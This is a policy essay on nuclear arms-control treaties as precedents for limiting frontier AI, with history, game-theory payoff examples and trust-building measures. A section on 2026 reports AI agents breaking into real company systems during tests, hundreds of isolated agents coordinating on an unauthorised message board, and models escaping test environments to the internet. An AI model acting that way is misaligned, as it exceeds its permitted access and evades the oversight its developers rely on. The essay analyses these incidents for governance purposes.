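# The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty as precedents for international limits on AI

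## The two treaties and why they are cited for AI

In the late 1960s, while they had missiles aimed at each other, the United States and the Soviet Union joined two treaties that limit nuclear weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place such weapons in orbit or on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), forbids their spread to more states. Both remain in force, and company heads and scholars now cite them as models for an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence. The two treaties limit different things, bind different states and have different means of checking compliance, so how useful either is as a model for AI depends on which part of it someone proposes to copy.

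### What the treaties require

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circular *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970). The treaty's text, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), divides members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article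 III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars every member from supplying them with such material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless safeguards apply. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It also provided for a conference after twenty-five years, which extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995.

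Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA safeguards only for the states that gave up nuclear weapons. The treaty gives no inspector a mandate to check whether the five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their promises not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Outer Space Treaty in December 1966. It opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October 1967. Article IV, its central arms provision, sets different rules for orbit and for celestial bodies, according to the text in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, a collection from UNOOSA, the UN's space office. In orbit, it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. States may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, and may not build military bases, test weapons of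 any type or hold military manoeuvres there. Carrying weapons through space remains lawful, according to the International Trade Centre's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, so a missile that crosses space on the way to its target does not breach the ban. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise them. Article XII opens stations and vehicles on celestial bodies to visits by other members, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice. Withdrawing is simpler than under the NPT, because Article XVI lets any member leave with a year's notice and without giving a reason.

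The Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty* lists no compliance measures, only a duty to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about space activities. This slightly understates the treaty's provisions, since Article XII creates a right to visit facilities on celestial bodies. That right does not cover satellites in orbit, where a nuclear weapon would have been of most military use, so each state has had to rely on its own sensors to monitor them.

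### Three kinds of limit

People who invoke "nuclear arms control" for AI often run together three kinds of agreement that ask different things of different states.

The NPT bans the spread of nuclear weapons. It set no ceiling on American or Soviet arsenals, and its only requirement concerning the superpowers' own stockpiles was the promise in Article VI to negotiate. The Outer Space Treaty bans the deployment of weapons of mass destruction in space. It did not require any country to give up weapons it already had, so the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* groups it with the "nonarmament" treaties. By contrast, New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. This is arms control in the narrow sense, which restricts the leading powers in what they compete over.

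| Kind of limit | Nuclear example | Who gives something up | A possible counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on spread | NPT | States without the weapon | Keeping the most capable models, and the chips needed to build them, from states and groups that lack them |
| Ban on deployment in one place | Outer Space Treaty | Every member, but only in that place | No AI system with authority to launch nuclear weapons |
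| Cap on rivals' arsenals | New START | The leading powers | A ceiling on the computing power that American and Chinese developers may use to train a model |

A proposal that the United States and China both slow down their most advanced AI work belongs in the bottom row. Its supporters often cite the NPT, but that treaty is weak evidence that rivals will accept such a slowdown, because the superpowers that wrote it accepted no comparable limit on themselves.

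### What there is to limit in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data. The calculations gradually adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in operations (FLOP) or in chips, the specialised processors in AI data centres. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report or to submit to tests.

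### Who draws the comparison

The best-known call for an AI counterpart to the IAEA came from three founders of OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than human-level AI. An international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. The three men hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this practicable. They imagined companies first adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily and individual countries then implementing it, and they wanted models below the threshold to be exempt from licences and audits.

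OpenAI's proposal borrows the idea of inspectors from nuclear history, but not the NPT's division of members. Under the NPT, inspectors visit states that have promised not to build the weapon, while the authority OpenAI proposes would inspect whoever was furthest ahead. The same post also suggests an agreement to limit the annual growth of capability at the frontier, which is closer to New START than to the NPT because it would cap the leaders. The IAEA's record in non-nuclear-weapon states can show whether inspection is technically feasible, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the leading powers would let inspectors in.

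Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has reportedly made the IAEA comparison too. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reports that in talks with peers he likened the eventual international role of a body he proposes to that of the IAEA, but it does not quote him directly on this. According to Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), the plan he published in July 2026 draws on a domestic model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private American body that regulates stockbrokers. Leading AI firms would fund the new organisation, independent experts would run it, and companies would submit models for up to 30 days of review. If dangers mounted, the organisation could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

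In The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, Hassabis argues that America should go first and that other countries will follow to keep access to American technology and the American market. A body modelled on FINRA would therefore get its power from that access instead of from a treaty, at least at the start. It is unclear whether China would accept this. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that Beijing has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one under American leadership.

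The case for the Outer Space Treaty comes chiefly from Verity Harding, formerly DeepMind's head of policy. In *Lessons from history* (2020), she disputes the belief among AI researchers that tension between great powers rules out even an agreement on general principles. She argues that states in 1967 faced a world at least as dangerous and still agreed that space was "the province of all mankind". She also counts the treaty's brevity in its favour, because settling for a limited text allowed its drafters to establish a basic framework before anyone walked on the Moon. In a later interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's think tank, she called the nuclear arms race the wrong analogy for AI and again offered the space treaty as an example of cooperation between rivals.

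Harding concedes that the treaty has aged. She writes that it doesn't help with space debris or plans for satellite warfare, and that its drafters did not foresee companies such as SpaceX. She concedes too much about private companies, because Article VI covers "non-governmental entities" by name and makes their governments answerable for them. The drafters may not have imagined a private launch industry, but they wrote a rule that covers one. Since private firms build most frontier AI, that rule may be more useful to AI negotiators than the language about mankind. Harding's argument also relies much more on the treaty's principles than on its weapons ban. It supports the claim that rivals can agree on something early, but leaves open whether they would agree to a restriction that hurt their own interests.

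### What a precedent can be used for

Like these writers, academics want different things from history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, then checked their reference lists for more. The review included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case, works without recommendations, and works that argued only for extending existing law to particular AI applications such as weapons. The review is therefore a good guide to how people use the comparison once they have decided it is worth making, but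 it cannot show how many specialists think it is.

The 43 works fall into four problem areas. One group studies the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Toby Ord, for example, points to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a reason not to put off AI safety work until powerful AI is close, because even with wartime secrecy, rivals would be close behind and there would be little time left. A second group covers strategy between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the prospect of attacks on a state's AI infrastructure deters it from seeking dominance.

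The third area is international institutions and agreements, where the NPT and the IAEA are prominent examples. Most of the analyses Hatz found express caution about copying the IAEA. They cite the agency's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the pace of AI development, the large role of private firms, and the lack of shared alarm like that which followed Hiroshima. The fourth area is domestic safety regulation, where writers borrow from the licensing and liability rules for nuclear power plants. Hatz finds these writers fairly optimistic, which is unsurprising because a national regulator does not need a rival's consent.

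Across all four areas, Hatz finds that the nuclear precedent is useful as more than a template, meaning a policy or institution to transfer directly. It can serve as a warning. For example, the Baruch Plan's failure is a reason to avoid proposals that would lock in one country's lead. It provides a vocabulary, such as the theory of deterrence, for describing competition between states. It also makes bold proposals for AI harder to dismiss as naive, because serious officials once considered a measure of similar scope, international control of the atom. In Hatz's account, only a template requires the two technologies to be closely alike. The other uses require some minimal common ground, and a warning can even come from a difference, as when a method that worked for uranium does not work for software.

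This seems right about the technologies, and it answers critics who think the differences between a warhead and a computer program settle the question. But a warning drawn from a past failure requires the politics to be similar, even if the technologies are entirely different. The Baruch Plan is a useful warning for AI negotiators only if Beijing would view an American-designed scheme roughly as Moscow did in 1946. Citing the past to justify bold proposals requires the least similarity, but it also proves the least, since most of the bold proposals of the 1940s failed.

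The agency that OpenAI's founders described uses the nuclear regime as a template, so it has to meet the stricter test, which requires AI to resemble nuclear technology in the features on which the borrowed mechanism depends. Safeguards under Article III apply to nuclear material, which is physical, measurable and necessary for building a bomb. Chips are AI's closest equivalent. In a 2024 study that Hatz discusses, Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that chips can be controlled because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, while data and algorithms offer no such means of control. They also note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of model weights has no nuclear equivalent. Once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, controlling the chips that trained it can no longer stop its spread.

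## How shared danger brought rivals to negotiate

Fear of nuclear war can't fully explain why the superpowers negotiated the treaties of the 1960s, although people who cite the treaties usually explain them that way. Governments were frightened in 1946 too, less than a year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the negotiations they held that year produced no agreement.

### The failure of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly authorised an Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control atomic energy. To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. The committee asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to draft a policy. The result was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi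 and Dafoe, 2021) calls it the most detailed American proposal for international control.

The consultants assumed that inspections alone could not stop a government from building bombs. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all fissionable raw materials and run every activity with a military use. States could keep their power plants and peaceful research, but the authority would license the plants and supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could make into a weapon. The authority would spread its reactors and factories across several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in phases, but would continue its own atomic work until the authority existed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have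 rested on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, so the plan needed Moscow's goodwill from the start.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the plan revolutionary, but it was also more hawkish than the report behind it. Baruch wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to threaten violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack. He returned much of the mining and refining to private industry and insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the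 United States gave up anything comparable, and Washington could then have abandoned the process with little loss.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, so each government was asking the other to take the biggest risk first. Under his proposal, states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Only the United States had any at the time. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

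Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study Hatz reviewed, conclude that Soviet leaders saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Mistrust had been growing for a year, and it deepened in February and March 1946, when a Soviet spy ring was exposed and the Soviet Union missed a deadline over Iran. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, American officials had given up hope of an agreement and both sides were negotiating for propaganda. Ten countries voted for the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their weapons programmes throughout, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

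Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They conclude that a spectacular new technology and a sense of crisis can turn a proposal that would normally look naive into official policy. But the support may be shallow or cynical, and cooperation carries its own strategic risks. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

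An event that shows how dangerous a weapon is also shows states how much they would gain by having it. The bombing of Japan made people want international control, but it also led Stalin's government to speed up its bomb project and Britain to restart its own.

### What had changed by 1963

In 1946 American leaders could still imagine that their nuclear monopoly would keep them safe. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. The number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates mutual assured destruction to the late 1950s. Under this doctrine, each side has enough weapons that would survive a first strike to make devastating retaliation almost certain. Oppenheimer anticipated this in 1953, when he compared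 the two countries to scorpions in a bottle. The Bloomberg columnist Kluth revives the image for AI in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. By 1962 no American or Soviet leader could expect to win a nuclear war without the ruin of his own country.

The Cuban Missile Crisis made the shared danger vivid. In October 1962 American reconnaissance planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two governments were close to war. According to an essay in *Foreign Affairs* (September 2026; published in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval), they were one or two decisions away from a nuclear exchange. American officers drew up plans to invade the island without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear presence there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet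 airspace, the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

Within a year of the crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, and the two treaties followed later in the decade. The order of events doesn't prove that the crisis caused the agreements. The superpowers also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and they would have wanted this even without the Cuban crisis. But the crisis made both leaders experience the same danger at the same time, which Hiroshima had not done.

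### Why fear alone is not enough

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why fear can lead to agreement in one case and not in another. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing also risks a catastrophe, which lowers both players' payoffs by 10, whoever caused it. The numbers are made up, and the table shows one player's average payoff under two assumptions about the risk.

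| What happens | Low risk: 5% if one races, 7.5% if both do | High risk: 20% if one races, 30% if both do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The player races, the rival holds back | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| The player holds back, the rival races | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Both race | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

When the risk is low, each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Racing yields a payoff of 3.5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1.25 instead of −0.5 if the rival races. Both players therefore race and get 1.25 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

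At high risk, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back (3 instead of 2), but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races (−1 instead of −2). If a player thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q − 2(1 − q), or 5q − 2, and racing is worth 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1. Holding back is better only if q is more than one half, so each side has to think the other is more likely than not to keep its word.

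With these payoffs, if a government's rival holds back, the government does best to hold back too once racing alone would create a risk of catastrophe above 10%. If the rival is racing, holding back is best only if joining would add more than 20 percentage points of risk, because joining adds 2 to the government's payoff and a catastrophe subtracts 10. In the high-risk column, the second racer adds only 10 percentage points. A government can therefore sincerely believe that a race is very dangerous and still join it, because most of the danger exists whether it joins or not.

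Each side needs less confidence in the other if being betrayed would do it less harm. If monitoring let a deceived player notice early and partly catch up, raising its payoff from 0 to 0.5, a one-third probability that the other side would cooperate would be enough. The Cuban missile crisis may have increased confidence as well as fear. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles and Kennedy did not invade, so each had seen the other show restraint when war was possible.

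Shared danger may not bring rivals to negotiate if they disagree about how great the risk is. A government that believes the risk is low will race whatever its rival does. Even if its rival believes the risk is high, it will race too if it knows what the first government thinks. Negotiation therefore requires both governments to be afraid and each to know that the other is.

Kluth thinks the game of Chicken fits AI better than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash. The example becomes Chicken if a lone racer creates a 5% risk and two racers create a 30% risk. A player facing a racer then does better to give way (−0.5 instead of −1), so each tries to convince the other that it will never stop. This requires the second racer to add most of the danger, as it would if competitors' haste were the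 main cause of accidents. If one careless developer could cause the catastrophe alone, the high-risk column is closer to the truth.

Kluth also notes that players who face each other repeatedly in the Prisoner's Dilemma can reach stable cooperation, because each can retaliate for a betrayal in the next round. He sees Cold War deterrence as an example. But the players have to expect further rounds, and Kluth quotes Donald Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins", which suggests a contest with a permanent winner.

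### The alarms of 2026

AI developers had alarming incidents of their own in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). According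 to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, models from Google and Meta had also escaped a test environment and reached the internet without permission.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of progress and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to match it. Neither company needed its rivals to show restraint before doing this, but coordinating the pace of progress does require that restraint, and it was still only a proposal.

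Washington's response combined light oversight with a refusal to slow down. In June, Trump signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release, according to the introduction to *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026). At the end of September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. But he had also ruled out "putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

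Officials in Washington also use the nuclear comparison, often as a reason to hurry, because they fear coming second. In 2024, a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and a few months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2," according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

Beijing's view is harder to determine. Kluth argues that China cannot ease off without losing as long as it is slightly behind, but this is a columnist's inference about its incentives, not stated Chinese policy. After Trump met Xi Jinping in late September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Talks require little of either government, so the agreement is very weak evidence of how seriously either takes the danger.

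A government may race because it thinks the risk is low, or because it thinks the risk is high but distrusts its rival. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better evidence of danger might move a government that thinks the risk is low. A government that is already frightened needs a way to check on its rival, and another warning from scientists would do little to help. Trump's public remarks suggest that he thinks the risk is low, or at least lower than the risk of losing the race.

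### Whether agreement needs a catastrophe

According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the 2026 incidents are unlikely to create the lasting political pressure that a durable system of oversight would need, because their significance is ambiguous, they are remote from most people's lives, and they have not yet caused large-scale harm. AI has had no decisive moment like the use of nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War, when fear turned into political action, though the essay does not recommend waiting for one. *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a summary of the essay by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, names Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the moment that AI lacks.

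Zaidi and Dafoe make a similar point when listing differences between nuclear weapons and AI. A bomb is obviously dangerous, while the accident risks of AI are subtler, depend more on theory, or sound far-fetched. People in the postwar years had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The bombing of Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed, and an arms race followed. The treaties came after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which no nuclear weapon went off. If a near miss was enough to bring rivals to negotiate then, one might be enough for AI.

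I find this reply only partly convincing, because the near miss in Cuba depended on Hiroshima.

Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew what a nuclear explosion does to a city, so nobody had to persuade them of what they had just avoided. Specialists disagree about what the attack on Hugging Face nearly led to, if anything. In 1962 Washington and Moscow also both had forces in danger, whereas in 2026 the companies that reported escapes were all American and Beijing was an outside observer. An incident that frightened Washington and Beijing about the same thing would more closely resemble the Cuban missile crisis. Hoping for one would be reckless, since the *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes the outcome in 1962 partly to luck.

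### Whether the American lead rules out a deal

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the bomb's spread. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until those powers share an idea of what stability would mean. Some people would go further and say that rivals must be roughly equal before they accept limits. If so, the American lead over China is a serious problem.

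The 1960s suggest that rivals don't need equal arsenals to negotiate. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, and still had more when the two countries signed the treaties. It negotiated anyway, because its larger arsenal could not protect its cities. The superpowers did not cap their own missiles until the Moscow agreements of 1972, when Soviet missile forces had roughly caught up. *The Baruch Plan*, a study the House Foreign Affairs Committee issued after those agreements, looked to 1946 for lessons for the next round of talks.

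The United States had reasons to bargain even while it alone had the bomb. Byrnes had taken a hard line on the bomb, but in December 1945 he adopted a staged plan for giving it up, after finding that it was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. A country that is ahead may also doubt that its lead will last. In 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. If the United States is ahead in AI only "by a nose", as Kluth describes Trump's view, it has even more reason to doubt its lead now.

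How much the lead matters depends on which danger the two governments fear. A lead offers no protection against developers losing control of a model, since both countries are vulnerable wherever the accident happens. But if the governments fear that the winner will dominate the loser, the country in front has much less to worry about and the one behind has a strong reason to keep going.

The terms of an agreement also matter. In the high-risk column, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each player. Suppose instead that a freeze at today's level would leave China permanently second and be worth only 1.5 to it. Racing while the United States held back would bring China 2, so it would race even if it trusted the United States completely and agreed that the risk was 20%. Baruch's plan had this flaw, and a freeze on AI could repeat it unless the follower got something in return, such as access to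 the benefits of the leader's models.

Nuclear weapons also had a natural stopping point that AI may lack. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas they see no obvious plateau for AI. A Soviet leader could feel safe enough to sign a treaty even with fewer warheads, but a Chinese leader with weaker AI might never feel that safe, particularly if the American lead also threatened China's nuclear forces. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a gap in AI capabilities can endanger nuclear deterrence, and notes that planners have long considered strikes meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. If better AI made such a strike look feasible, the weaker side would have one more reason not to stop developing its own AI.

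The American lead is therefore a bigger obstacle to some agreements than to others. A ban on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons would require about the same sacrifice from both countries, whichever has the better models. A ceiling on training compute would resemble the limits of 1972, and if it took effect now, it would keep China in second place.

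## Small steps that built trust

Before the treaties of 1967 and 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union reached two smaller agreements in the summer of 1963. One set up a direct line for messages between the two governments, and the other banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where both countries kept testing. Neither agreement reduced anyone's arsenal, but they gave each government several years of evidence about whether the other kept its promises. American and Chinese leaders have been taking small steps on AI since 2024, though most of their promises are much harder to check.

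### The hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a faster communications line, which opened on 30 August.

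The line carried text rather than speech. Each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the other, which gave leaders time to think and avoided errors by interpreters working at speed. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Operators encrypted each message with a tape of random characters used only once. This method is unbreakable if used properly, and because it was already public knowledge, neither side had to reveal anything about its own secret codes. The operators also exchanged test messages around the clock, so each side could see that the other was staffing the line.

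The hotline was a confidence-building measure, a small step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without restricting any capability. During the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why American carrier aircraft had taken off. Soviet officers tracking those aircraft might otherwise have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

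A hotline can't slow an arms race, however. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, four years after the line opened, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the 1980s. A hotline also helps only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had set up a direct telephone link fifteen years earlier.

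### The test ban and the inspections it avoided

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three governments had been negotiating a ban on all tests since 1958. They also kept an informal moratorium for almost three years, until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961 with a series of tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded.

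The talks stalled over underground tests because these were hard to detect. An explosion in the open air releases radioactive debris that drifts across borders, and American aircraft had discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting such debris. A contained underground explosion mainly produces a tremor, and seismologists of the early 1960s could not reliably tell a small explosion from one of the many earthquakes in Soviet territory. The United States therefore wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors.

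The United States asked for about twenty such visits a year in 1960, later for eight to ten, and finally for seven. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told Soviet diplomats this would be enough, but Dean denied saying this. When the United States held out for more, Khrushchev concluded that the Americans had misled him, and he withdrew the offer.

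The difference between three visits and seven mattered. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 tremors a year remain unexplained, that six of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three visits would catch at least one test about 28% of the time, and seven would catch at least one about 54% of the time. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious tremors would do better, but neither number of visits would have guaranteed catching a test. The negotiators had also still not settled how large an area a team could search or who would belong to it.

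Politics at home made a compromise harder. Soviet officials regarded foreign inspectors as spies, and secrecy had helped them hide how few long-range missiles they had. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators distrusted any ban that relied on Soviet honesty.

The three governments ended the deadlock by excluding underground tests from the ban. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that new talks would be held in Moscow and said that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. The talks took under two weeks and produced a ban with much the same scope as one the Soviet Union had rejected a year earlier.

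Both sides gave up the ability to measure how a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere affected missiles and radar, and very large bombs were impractical to test underground. But both could go on developing warheads, and Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing to win over the military and the Senate. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to join, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

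In return, each superpower learned that it could check an agreement with its own equipment. Arms controllers call this equipment "national technical means". It includes satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring that let a state watch a rival without entering its territory. A week after the treaty took effect, the United States launched the first two Vela satellites to look for nuclear explosions in space.

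The two governments also learned how to handle possible violations. The treaty forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, and a Soviet test in January 1965 did so. The United States asked for an explanation but stayed in the treaty. Some American tests leaked too. Both governments treated these incidents as containment failures rather than as cheating.

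As with the Cuban crisis, the order of events alone can't show that these early steps caused the later treaties. The NPT's text is firmer evidence, because its drafters took the withdrawal clause almost word for word from the test ban treaty.

### How a kept promise changes expectations

A small promise can help because a government learns something about its rival each time the rival has a chance to cheat and doesn't. Suppose a government sees a 40% chance that its rival is dependable and a 60% chance that it is an opportunist. A dependable rival would keep a certain small promise in 95% of years, and an opportunist in 70%. After one year in which the rival keeps its word, the chance that it is dependable is

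0.4 × 0.95 ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70) = 0.38 ÷ 0.80 = 47.5%.

After two such years the chance is 55%, and after five it is 75%. In the high-risk race from the previous section, holding back was the better choice for a government only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If dependable rivals hold back in that race and opportunists don't, two years of keeping the promise are enough to change the government's decision. Trust is lost more quickly, since a breach in the first year would cut the chance from 40% to 10%.

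These results assume that the government detects every breach. If it detected only one in ten, two years without a detected breach would raise the 40% only to 41%, and it would take sixteen such years to pass 50%. The test ban provided good evidence because a forbidden explosion was so hard to hide.

Keeping a promise is also no evidence of dependability if there is nothing to gain from breaking it, because an opportunist would keep it just as often as a dependable rival. The hotline was close to this kind of promise, since both governments wanted a working line whatever else they intended. The test ban was harder to keep, because weapons designers and generals in both countries had reasons to continue testing in the atmosphere. Even so, a patient opportunist could keep small promises in order to cheat on a large one, so a good record on small matters can justify a somewhat larger agreement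 but not an unlimited one.

### Scientists and safety engineers

Scientists from the two blocs met privately before their governments agreed on anything. The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein appealed to scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could record tremors inside a country without foreign staff. Khrushchev's government soon offered to accept three on Soviet territory.

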